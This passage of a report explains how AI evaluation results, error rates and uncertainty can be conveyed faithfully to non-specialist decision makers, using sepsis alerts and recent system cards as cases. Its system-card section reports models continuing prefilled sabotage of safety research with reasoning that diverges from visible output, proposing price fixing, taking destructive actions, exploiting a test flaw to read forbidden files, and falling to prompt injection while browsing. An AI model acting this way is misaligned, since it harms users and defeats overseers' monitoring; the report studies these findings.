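The plain sentence is easy to understand but slightly inexact. Most readers would take "prompted" to mean the wording of the question, whereas temperature and length are settings for generating an answer. Under Reuel and colleagues' rule, a report that printed every question in full but omitted the temperature would still trigger the flag, and the plain sentence would be misleading. A regulator might ask the developer for the prompts, receive them and consider the matter closed. A better sentence would be "The report omits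 some of the settings needed to repeat this test."

Reuel and colleagues assign no grades or pass marks because they want to make omissions visible without enforcing a standard. This avoids the problems of a rating, but non-specialists must still decide for themselves how much a missing setting matters. Early feedback from the interviewees was mostly positive, and one said the cards saved time, but a systematic study of how people use them is still to come.

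### An audit of published results

Reuel and colleagues also used the cards to audit the public record, which at the time held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. When the results were grouped into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one field needed to reproduce the test.

The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the plan and the limits of the test were always missing. Across 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both developers and outside evaluators had published results, the outside evaluators had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, and the developers had filled in none.

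For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where more than one had, the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in only 7.2% of pairs. But of the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, 94 differed by more than the threshold.

A missing field does not make a score wrong, and some of the settings may be in documents that the database did not capture. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, or about three out of 28. Many of those fields come from separate benchmark descriptions, which the database had for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably has no description in the database, and its low completeness may partly reflect gaps in the collection.

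Even so, the audit limits what a short summary can honestly include. Suppose a ministry is choosing between two language models, and each developer has reported its own model's score on a legal benchmark. One leads by 3%. In over half of those 181 cases, the scores that different organisations reported for the same model differed by more than that, so the lead could easily come from the test settings. A label that printed the two scores side by side would give the ministry a ranking that the evidence doesn't support.

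No format can fix this, because a summary cannot supply settings that nobody wrote down. A writer can state who ran each test and that the settings are unknown, and can leave out rankings based on small differences. The ministry can also ask both developers for the missing settings, or run the two models itself on a few hundred of its own documents. For a high-consequence decision, running the models is better because it also shows whether the benchmark resembles the ministry's work.

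The audit is also relevant to maturity scores because a system can reach level 3 for performance in the TCMM through tests that nobody outside the company could repeat. With a note on reproducibility beside the level, readers would know whether outsiders can repeat the tests.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to inform users. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear to the deployer (the organisation using the system). The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and how the provider measured it, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight and maintenance required. Where appropriate, they must also include performance for particular groups of people and information about the training and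 test data. After purchase, deployers must use the instructions to monitor the system.

Article 13 has two large gaps for high-consequence settings. It protects the organisation that uses a system, so it does not give patients a label. The Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so a defence ministry or a nonproliferation office has to get the same information through its contracts.

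The start date has also been uncertain. The Act originally set August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Lohachab and colleagues warned in August 2026 that the requirements might still change. A buyer should therefore confirm which date applies to a product before relying on Article 13. In the meantime, the buyer can use the article's list as questions for the vendor.

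In the United States, medical devices must already carry directions for use, and in January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on how this should apply to AI. The draft recommends telling users that a device contains AI, what its inputs and outputs are, how well it performed and on what data, and what its known limitations are. It includes a sample model card. Lohachab and colleagues still describe the document as a draft, and even final FDA guidance is not binding.

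Past disclosure suggests that recommendations may not be enough. Moon and colleagues cite a 2021 investigation by the news outlet STAT, which found that only seven of 161 AI devices recently cleared by the FDA disclosed the racial breakdown of their training data, and only 13 disclosed the gender breakdown. Those devices predate the draft, and practice may have improved since.

The US rules on health records went further than the FDA's draft, but regulators are now withdrawing that part. American hospitals need certified records software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users 31 facts about that tool (known as source attributes). These include who built, funded and maintains the tool, its intended patients, its risks, its training data and how well it works. *The Governance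 Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule called HTI-5 in October 2026 that abolishes the requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that certification will no longer require developers to display the attributes, keep them up to date or manage the risks of their predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The requirement therefore still applies in early December, but developers have little reason to invest in meeting it.

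ONC justified the change by saying that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. It also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but the rule removes or revises 21 certification criteria, so that figure does not show what the AI labels cost.

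A large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some argued that the label's real readers were the hospital teams that choose tools and oversee their safety. Nonalgorithmic makes the same argument and adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's device review. ONC's observation about clinicians may well be correct, but it is weak evidence against a label used mainly by committees, months before a clinician sees the tool.

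From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing them into the purchase contract and requiring an update whenever the model changes. Large hospital groups can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to employ someone who could reconstruct the information independently.

### One format or several

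The main argument for a common format is that a committee comparing five products needs the same facts about each in the same place. Developers would also fill in one form instead of a different one for each customer, and readers would notice a blank under a required heading more easily than an omission from free text. Sendak and colleagues call on practitioners and regulators to agree on a standard. Mamirov and colleagues found inconsistent documentation, which is a result of not having one.

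Different formats, however, let each reader find the facts that would change their decision. The man with the heart monitor needed to know what the button was for, and the Dutch clinicians wanted to know whom the developer had excluded. A single form that met every reader's needs would soon be as long as a short technical record. ONC's decision shows another risk, that people may judge a single label by the readers who use it least.

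Standardising the underlying record rather than the front page would resolve much of the disagreement. Developers could report the same fields with the same definitions, and hospitals, regulators or patient groups could each create their own front page from them. Evaluation Cards already work roughly like this. But the arrangement depends on agreed metrics, which the current labels mostly lack, and on developers supplying the facts, which the audit suggests they often don't.

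Someone would also have to choose what goes on each front page, and many readers would never look further. The test for summaries described earlier is a better guide to that choice than the difficulty of the material. The share of cases the watch app misses may be harder to explain than its FDA clearance, but it belongs on the front page because a patient with palpitations whose watch has given no alert needs it to decide whether to call a doctor.

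## Stating error rates and uncertainty to non-specialists

An accurate summary can still mislead readers who misinterpret a number. Suppose a hospital is considering a sepsis alert, and the developer correctly reports that it catches 90% of cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of other patients. Many people would conclude that a patient who triggers the alert probably has sepsis, but whether that is true depends on how common sepsis is among the hospital's patients (the base rate).

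On a general ward where 10 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the alert catches 9 of them. It also goes off for 10% of the other 990, or 99 patients, so only 9 of its 108 alerts are real. In an emergency department where 100 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, the alert catches 90 of them and goes off for 90 others, so half of its 180 alerts are real.

| Per 1,000 patients | General ward | Emergency department |
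|---|---|---|
| Had sepsis, alert went off | 9 | 90 |
| Had sepsis, no alert | 1 | 10 |
| No sepsis, alert went off | 99 | 90 |
| No sepsis, no alert | 891 | 810 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 50% |
| Share of patients the system gets right | 90% | 90% |

The system is 90% accurate in both places, but a nurse can't use that figure to judge how likely an alert is to be right. On the general ward, a device that never went off would be 99% accurate, because only 1% of cases there warrant an alert.

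If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real cases the system catches and *f* its false alarm rate, then by Bayes' theorem:

share of alerts that are real = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When real cases are rare, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on false alarms. If the developer improved the alert until it caught every case of sepsis on the ward, that share would only rise from 8% to 9%. To make half of the alerts real without catching more cases, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9%.

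A developer can also report the share of alerts that are real, but that figure applies only where the base rate is similar to the test's. If half of the test patients had sepsis, 90% of the alerts in the test would be real, compared with 8% on the ward. The 84% on Yoo and colleagues' label for a watch app is such a figure, and it would be lower among young, healthy users, few of whom have an irregular heartbeat.

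### Natural frequencies

The counts in the table are natural frequencies, whole numbers that follow one group of people through a test. The alternative is to give the reader three percentages to combine (here 1%, 90% and 10%). Psychologists have compared the two formats for three decades, usually by asking people to work out what a positive result means.

People solve Bayesian reasoning problems more often when the figures are given as natural frequencies (counts such as 10 out of 1,000) than as probabilities. The review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that in a 1995 study by Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, 48% of participants answered correctly with natural frequencies and 22% with probabilities. A later meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found 24% and 4%, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber,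 Binder and Krauss, 2018). Professionals also benefit from natural frequencies. Gigerenzer reports in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out from percentages how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer, but 87% could after training in how to convert percentages into natural frequencies.

Even with natural frequencies, about three quarters of the people in the meta-analysis got the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many people convert the counts back into percentages, as they learned to do at school, and then get stuck.

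Wording also affects how well people understand the numbers. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments with 4,909 adults, in which natural frequencies produced more correct answers than probabilities only when the text was also improved. In one problem, a screening test for Down syndrome is positive for 12 of the 15 women carrying an affected child and for 799 of the other 9,985. The correct answer is that 12 of the 811 women with a positive result are carrying an affected child. With the standard wording, 1.5% of participants got this right. This rose to 27.6% when the sentences were simpler, each number was clearly tied to its group, and the 799 was introduced with the words "In addition to those 12 women". In another experiment, 87% of participants could do the equivalent sum without a story around it, so most people's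 difficulty was working out which sum to do.

The format can also change the kind of mistake people make. In the last of these experiments, the correct answer was 29%. Participants who saw probabilities had a median error of 47 percentage points, which can only be an overestimate. Most of those who saw natural frequencies in the standard wording repeated the base rate of 1%, as if the positive result meant nothing. With an AI alert, people who overestimated would trust it too much, and people who repeated the base rate would ignore it.

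Researchers disagree about who benefits most from natural frequencies. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers. But the editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* describes a study in which grids showing natural frequencies helped patients with low numeracy more than other patients. The grids may explain the difference. In *Effects of visualizing statistical information*, adding a tree diagram or a table raised the share of correct answers from 26% to 51% with natural frequencies, but only from 2% to 6% with probabilities.

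Other findings are less encouraging for busy decision makers. The same editorial cites a study in which natural frequencies helped inexperienced business students more than experienced managers. In *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, the advantage of natural frequencies disappeared when people had to do a demanding memory task at the same time, which is somewhat like working on a busy ward. Sirota and colleagues also cite a study of prenatal screening in which no midwives answered correctly in either format.

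These experiments mostly test whether readers can calculate the answer, but the writer of a summary can do the calculation for them. A nurse who reads "about 9 of every 108 alerts are real" does not need to calculate anything. If the summary is for several sites, the writer can give the result for two or three base rates so that readers can pick the one closest to their own.

### Drug facts boxes

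The drug facts box is a good example of making figures easy for readers to compare. It is a table showing how many people benefited and how many had side effects, with one column for people who took a drug and another for people who took a placebo. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested it in two randomised trials, published in 2009. One group saw advertisements for real types of drug with the usual small print, and the other saw them with a facts box instead.

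The first trial had 231 participants and compared two heartburn drugs, one of them clearly better. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* reports that 70% of those with the box recognised the better drug as much more effective, compared with 8% of those without it. Similarly, 80% and 38% recognised that the side effects were similar. When the researchers asked which drug they would take, 68% of the people with the box chose the better one, compared with about 30% of the others, as Woloshin told WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*

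The second trial had 219 participants and covered drugs that prevent heart disease. Of the participants with the box, 72% correctly stated how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without it. Dartmouth Medicine adds that 65% of the group without the box overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These effects are much larger than most of those for natural frequencies, probably because readers could find the answers in the table without calculating anything. A large effect was also easier to achieve because the table was compared with the small print in an advertisement, which few people read. The trials measured what people understood and what they said they would choose, not what they did as patients.

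An AI summary could use the two columns to show what happens to 1,000 patients with the tool and without it. This would answer the question Goerss and colleagues' interviewees asked about added value. On the general ward, the alert catches 9 of 10 sepsis cases, but if the nurses already catch 8 without it, the hospital detects one more case for 99 false alarms. A developer that has never compared its tool with current practice would have to leave the second column blank, and the committee should know that this comparison is missing.

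### Confusion matrices for lay readers

The first four rows of the sepsis table contain the same information as a confusion matrix, the standard way of presenting a classifier's results. Specialists arrange the four counts in a square and call them true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, studied how lay readers interpret confusion matrices, using results from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend.

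In the first stage, all seven people interviewed and 98% of the 102 others surveyed had trouble with the terms. One interviewee could not tell whether "positive" meant that the program had rated a defendant as high risk or that the defendant had reoffended. Another participant thought whoever chose to present the data this way should be fired.

Shen and colleagues randomly assigned 483 people to one of five formats and asked them 11 questions, paying a bonus for correct answers. People who saw the standard confusion matrix got an average of 6.65 right. Replacing the technical terms with plain labels, such as "labeled high risk" and "reoffended", raised this to 8.18. A flow chart with the same labels, which led from the prediction to what actually happened, added another 0.73. Bar charts and tree diagrams did not significantly improve the total.

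Plain labels mostly helped people find a number and predict how the program would treat a new defendant. They made no significant difference to a group of four questions about comparisons and percentages. One of these asked what percentage of the people labelled high risk did not reoffend, which is like asking what percentage of alerts are false. The flow chart did help with the four questions. Even so, printing this percentage is safer than relying on readers to derive it.

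Participants answered more questions correctly with the flow chart than with the plainly labelled matrix, but they did not find it easier to understand. Asking readers which format they prefer, as Mingels and colleagues did with clinicians, is therefore not enough to show which one they understand best. The participants were online workers in the United States, and the study covered only one program with two possible predictions, so the flow chart's modest advantage may not hold for other systems.

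### Words such as "likely"

Many organisations describe uncertainty in words because numbers can seem too precise, but readers may interpret the same word differently. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of "likely", which one reader may take to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%.

The largest test of how people interpret words for probability comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its terms in a table, where "very likely" means a probability above 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to read sentences from the panel's reports, in 17 languages, and estimate the probabilities the panel meant. In every sample, the estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended.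 Most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, compared two groups of readers. One group saw the IPCC's sentences as published, along with the table of definitions. The other saw a numerical range beside each term, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)". Adding the ranges raised the share of readers' estimates within the official range from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". That is a large improvement, but about two thirds of the estimates were still outside a range printed in the same sentence.

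Budescu thinks part of the problem is that the panel's definitions don't match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from what American participants took the words to mean, then checked them against the answers of British and Australian participants. About 40% of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the panel's.

Organisations also define the same word differently. "Likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the IPCC and 60–90% at NATO, according to a table in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. An official who reads both IPCC reports and NATO intelligence would need to remember which scale each uses.

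Intelligence analysts use verbal probabilities such as "likely" professionally, but they too interpret them inconsistently. Dreslin and Baweja describe a 2025 study by Dhami and colleagues that compared these words with visual displays. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences between the words, but their interpretations were inconsistent in every format, so replacing words with pictures would not have solved the problem.

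In high-consequence settings, many important probabilities are close to 0 or 100%, where people misread words most. If a developer calls a dangerous failure "very unlikely" and means a chance of 1 in 1,000, readers may imagine something closer to 1 in 5 and reject a good system. Writers should give the number when they have it. When there is no number, as with Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", they should keep the word and explain the evidence behind it rather than invent a percentage.

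### One output and the evidence behind it

Summaries often conflate two kinds of uncertainty. A nurse looking at an alert wants to know how likely the patient is to have sepsis. A committee also needs to know how far to trust the test results that probability is based on.

Suppose the system gives a patient a 40% chance of sepsis. If this is based on 20 earlier patients with similar scores, 8 of whom had sepsis, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. If it is based on 2,000 patients, 800 of whom had sepsis, the range is 38% to 42%. These ranges are 95% confidence intervals, the usual measure of how much a result could vary by chance. The best estimate for this patient is about 40% in both cases, so a nurse should probably act the same way in both. But a committee with data on only 20 patients has good reason to ask for a larger trial.

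A writer can state a risk and the uncertainty in its estimate in two sentences: "Of every 100 patients with a score like this, we expect about 40 to have sepsis. This estimate comes from only 20 patients, so the real number could be as low as 22 or as high as 61." The US government's climate report, in a passage quoted in *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning*, similarly describes an increase in extreme heat as "virtually certain" and adds "high confidence" as a separate rating. Readers could easily think these mean the same thing, so full sentences are safer for non-specialists.

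It also helps to say why an output is uncertain, because the same "40%" can call for different responses. Dreslin and Baweja distinguish randomness that no further information would remove from gaps in a model's knowledge that more information might fill. If it is too early in a patient's illness for anyone to tell what is wrong, the nurse can only wait and check again. If the patient has a rare condition that was missing from the training data, the nurse should ask a doctor rather than rely on the score.

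Confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty due to chance in the test, and other sources of uncertainty can matter more. Suppose the developer tested the sepsis alert on 50 patients with sepsis and 1,000 without. Chance alone could put the share of alerts that are real on the general ward anywhere from about 6% to 10%. But if the hospital knows only that between 5 and 20 of every 1,000 ward patients develop sepsis, the share could be from 4% to 16%, even if the test results are exactly right. This hospital would learn more by counting its own sepsis cases than by asking the developer for a bigger test.

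### A worked rewrite

A technical report on this invented alert might describe its performance as follows:

> In a test on 1,050 past cases from one external site, none of them used in training, the model correctly identified 90% of the 50 positive cases (95% confidence interval 79–96%) and 90% of the 1,000 negative cases (95% confidence interval 88–92%). It is likely to perform similarly on other data.

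For the hospital committee, a writer could put it like this:

> About 10 of every 1,000 patients on your general wards develop sepsis. We expect the alert to catch 9 of them and miss 1. It will also go off for about 99 patients who do not have sepsis, so about 9 of every 108 alerts will be real. In your emergency department, where about 100 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, about half of the alerts will be real. The developer tested the alert on the records of 1,050 patients at another hospital, but nobody has tested it at yours. Only 50 of those patients had sepsis, and the alert caught 45. With so few cases, the share it catches in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

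The biggest change is adding the hospital's own base rates, which the developer could not have known. The writer needed them to say what an alert means on either ward.

The writer has replaced "sensitivity" and "specificity" with descriptions of patients whom the alert catches, misses or flags by mistake, in line with Shen and colleagues' finding about plain labels. The counts for the general ward all refer to the same 1,000 patients, and the word "also" shows that the 99 false alarms are in addition to the 9 real ones, much like Sirota and colleagues' improved wording. The writer also states the total.

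The rewrite omits balanced accuracy because it is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it adds nothing. The rewrite keeps the interval for sensitivity and adds the reason it is so wide. It leaves out the interval for specificity because the uncertainty about the base rate matters more on the general ward. A committee worried about the nurses' workload might want that interval included, since it means that the 99 false alarms could be between about 80 and 120.

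"Likely to generalise" was the hardest phrase to translate. The developer gave no probability, so the writer could not add a range without making one up. The writer instead stated where the developer tested the alert and that nobody has tested it locally, so a committee can ask for a trial.

The plain version has almost three times as many words as the original, so a writer with one page can treat only a few figures this way and should choose the ones that could change the decision. It also helps to test the text on a few intended readers. Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* that material about medicines can look simple and still fail to convey critical information. For the sepsis alert, the writer could ask two or three committee members how many of the next 100 alerts on a general ward they would expect to be real. If they answer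 90, the text needs more work.

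## Whether summaries stay faithful to the full record

A summary can word every number well and still give readers a different picture from the technical record. The simplest cause is leaving out a finding that would change a decision. A reassuring opening sentence has a similar effect, because readers form their impression from it and treat the problems that follow as details. A writer can also drop a qualification, so that "very low, but higher than before" becomes "very low", or overgeneralise a result, so that a finding from one hospital becomes a claim about all hospitals. Summaries also go out of date when the developer updates the model or corrects the record but nobody revises the summary.

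All of these occur in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, or in what others wrote about it. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer filters, for a few trusted partners. The card is over 300 pages long, and most decision makers would probably read only its two-page executive summary.

### "Low" and "very low"

In the executive summary of the 11 June version of the card, Anthropic rated alignment risk as "low". This is the risk that its models will cause serious harm through misaligned actions of their own. About 50 pages later, in the section assessing this risk, Anthropic rated it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary to match on 25 June, so for two weeks anyone who read only the summary had the wrong rating for one of the most serious risks in the card.

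The mistake suggests that nobody had carefully compared the summary's ratings with the sections they came from. It was hardly an attempt to reassure anyone, because it made the model look riskier than Anthropic thought it was.

Even after the correction, the summary leaves out the comparison with earlier models. In the body, Anthropic rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", a model from April. In the summary, it writes only that its assessment "remains" very low, so a reader would not know that the risk had recently risen. Anthropic also omits the comparison from the executive summary of the July card for Claude Opus 5, where it repeats that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk".

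The summary does warn that general release creates "new pathways" to harm, but does not name them. One of the two described in the body is a misaligned model undermining decisions within major governments. Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because it expects governments to use its models in limited ways, though it admits it sees little of how they use them. If a ministry read only the "very low" rating and gave the model wide-ranging work, it would weaken one of the assumptions behind that rating.

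### Sabotage in the UK tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested an early version of Mythos 5 as a research assistant on AI safety. The model did not sabotage the research on its own initiative. It partly refused to help in 7.2% of cases, less than half the rate of any of the three older Claude models in the comparison.

The institute then used a technique called prefilling, giving the model tasks that already contained steps sabotaging the research, as if the model had taken them itself. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage much more often than the older models did. Anthropic prints the institute's results in full, but describes the finding more vaguely towards the front of the card.

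| Place in the card | How the finding appears |
|---|---|
| UK results, pages 129–131 | Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14% of the time, Mythos Preview 2%, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 1% each |
| Alignment risk update, page 53 | Mythos 5 continued it "at higher rates than prior models", which Anthropic does not consider actively dangerous |
| Key alignment findings, page 100 | Mythos 5 continues prefilled misaligned actions "more readily" |
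| Executive summary, pages 3–4 | Nothing |

A summary could reasonably leave the finding out, because the institute says models may never meet such prefilled steps in real use and is unsure what the result means for deployment. But it also calls the increase "noteworthy", because a model might start on something harmful through a misunderstanding and then keep going. When the prefilled steps included reasoning and Mythos 5 continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its visible output disagreed 69% of the time, so someone watching only the output could have missed it.

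Whether the omission matters depends on the reader's decision. A hospital that wants a model to draft letters would probably choose the same one with or without the omitted information. With that information, a laboratory that planned to let the model run experiments unattended for days would have good reason to monitor it more closely.

The choice of outside tests in the summary is harder to defend. Anthropic names two outside testers there, METR and Gray Swan, both with favourable results, and calls Fable 5 "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8. It does not name Andon Labs, which had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business and reported a partial regression in alignment compared with Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices, which it had itself described as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation".

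The summary also states one result more broadly than the body does. In the summary, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". The body ties this claim to Petri, an automated test with 173 scenarios and simulated users, in which Mythos 5 was roughly tied with other recent Claude models for the best scores. Petri has about a quarter as many scenarios as Anthropic's internal audit and lacks the audit's real tools. The result is useful, but a buyer could easily read the summary's sentence as a general verdict on the market.

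### Prompt injection

For prompt injection (hidden instructions aimed at AI agents), Anthropic reports in the summary that Mythos 5 was "broadly comparable" to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, came between those two in coding and computer use, and had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. These claims match the body, but the summary omits web browsing, where the results were worst. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, except in the first row, which gives the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

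| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding, no added safeguards | 0.45% | 0.0% | 7.03% |
| Computer use, no added safeguards | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% |
| Browsing, no added safeguards | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Browsing, safeguards in use at release | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Browsing, updated safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |

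With the safeguards in use at release, attacks through web pages succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8. At least one attack worked against Mythos 5 in 25 of the 129 test environments, compared with five for Opus 4.8. In the summary, Anthropic highlights the benchmark that separates its models least. Anthropic says in the body that its models have scored at or near the maximum on it for several releases and that it has not found a good replacement.

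Anthropic responded to the browsing results by developing updated safeguards, which stopped every attack on Mythos 5, and said it planned to deploy them. A ministry that wanted an agent to read foreign news sites therefore needed to ask whether the product it was buying already had the update, but nothing in the summary would have prompted it to ask.

### Regressions that the summary states

Anthropic includes unfavourable findings about Mythos 5 in the executive summary. It says that the model is slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, often considers whether someone is testing it, and writes reasoning that is harder to follow. It also says that the judgement on novel biological and chemical weapons was "much less clear" than for earlier models.

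According to the summary, Mythos 5 "does sometimes still engage" in reckless actions. The word "still" makes this sound like an old problem that has persisted, which hides the increase described in the body, where Anthropic calls the result an apparent regression. Anthropic tested the models in situations where a Claude model had previously done damage. Mythos 5 was destructive more often than Opus 4.8, and its destructive actions affected more. Such behaviour was rare, at 1–2% of the coding sessions Anthropic examined.

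The summary discloses more about regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and says that updates to the claude.ai system prompt "largely dealt with" them. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, and this one applies only in Anthropic's own app. In the app, Fable 5 responded appropriately throughout 96% of the longer test conversations. Without those instructions, as when another company builds its own product on the model, the figure was 58%, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. The last two figures have wide margins of error, of 13 or 14 percentage points each, but the gap between Fable 5's results with and without the instructions is too large to be chance.

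A hospital building its own chatbot for patients would get the bare model and have to write its own safety instructions. A careful specialist could work this out from the words "claude.ai system prompt". If a hospital official shortened the sentence once more, to "the developer has largely fixed the self-harm problems", the new version would be wrong for that hospital.

### Simula's criticism

In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. It concluded that Anthropic had disclosed the regressions on sabotage, prompt injection and self-harm, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The centre considers this the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows.

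The criticism is fair for the sabotage and browsing results, but less so for self-harm, because Anthropic uses the word "regressions" about it in the executive summary.

The centre also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and calls the pattern frontier-wide. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than the other two companies about how its models compare with competitors' models and about test questions that had leaked into training data. A buyer who rejected Fable 5 because of the regressions in its card and chose a rival with a less detailed card might not get a safer system.

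Simula's article, itself a summary, departs from the record in the opposite direction. It reports that Mythos 5 sabotages AI safety research roughly seven times as often as older versions did. That figure comes from the 14% and 2% rates in the prefilled tests, but the article does not mention prefilling. A reader would think the assistant spontaneously sabotages one task in seven, although the institute saw sabotage only in tasks that already contained it.

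Parts of the article are also out of date. It says both models were shut down under a US export control order, but by 24 July Anthropic was describing Fable 5 as its most capable general-access model. The article also criticises a safeguard, hidden from users, that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks. This appears to be the original measure against using Fable 5 to build rival AI models. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced it with one that passes such requests to an older model and, in its apps, notifies the user.

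### Later system cards

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is about a third shorter than the June card, but its executive summary is twice as long and more direct about bad news. In the summary, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse than Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour and may be harder to monitor. It also reports that the model exploited a flaw in an outside partner's test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. A test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign produced scores in the range of the company's higher risk tier, a result Anthropic calls inconclusive in the summary.

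The September summary also explains that the alignment rating is now "low rather than very low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The uncorrected June summary had given the rating as "low" by mistake. Someone who compared that version with the September card would conclude that the risk had not changed, when Anthropic had raised its rating.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its rating on eight claims, made with different degrees of confidence. For example, Anthropic considers undetected severe misalignment across a model's behaviour "very unlikely", but if it did exist, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The second judgement is worth a sentence in any summary of the risk, because a ministry might accept a very unlikely failure more readily if it knew that somebody would catch it.

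One better summary is not enough to show a trend. Anthropic had also disclosed the cybersecurity incidents already, so they would have been hard to leave out.

### Summaries by language models

Many decision makers will ask a language model to shorten the record. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. Summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B contained broader conclusions than the originals in 26–73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human writers, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

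The same habit would distort a record about an AI system. A summary could turn "The alert caught 45 of 50 sepsis cases at one hospital" into "the alert catches 90% of sepsis cases", which is easier to read but omits the small sample and the single site. The models in that study are at least a year and a half old, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

Models do better when they only have to rearrange a text. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to move the contents of 48 model cards into a standard template. They told it to keep everything, add nothing and write "Not available" where a section had no content. To check the results, they broke each original card into separate facts, with a median of 69 per card, and looked for each one in the new version.

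In the median card, 4.5% of the facts were missing, or about three out of 69. Only 1.9% of sections contained misplaced material, and invented content was rare. This is a good result, but the model lost those facts even though the task required no shortening. Losing a detail such as the name of a software library does little harm, but the omission could be serious if the missing fact is "not tested on children".

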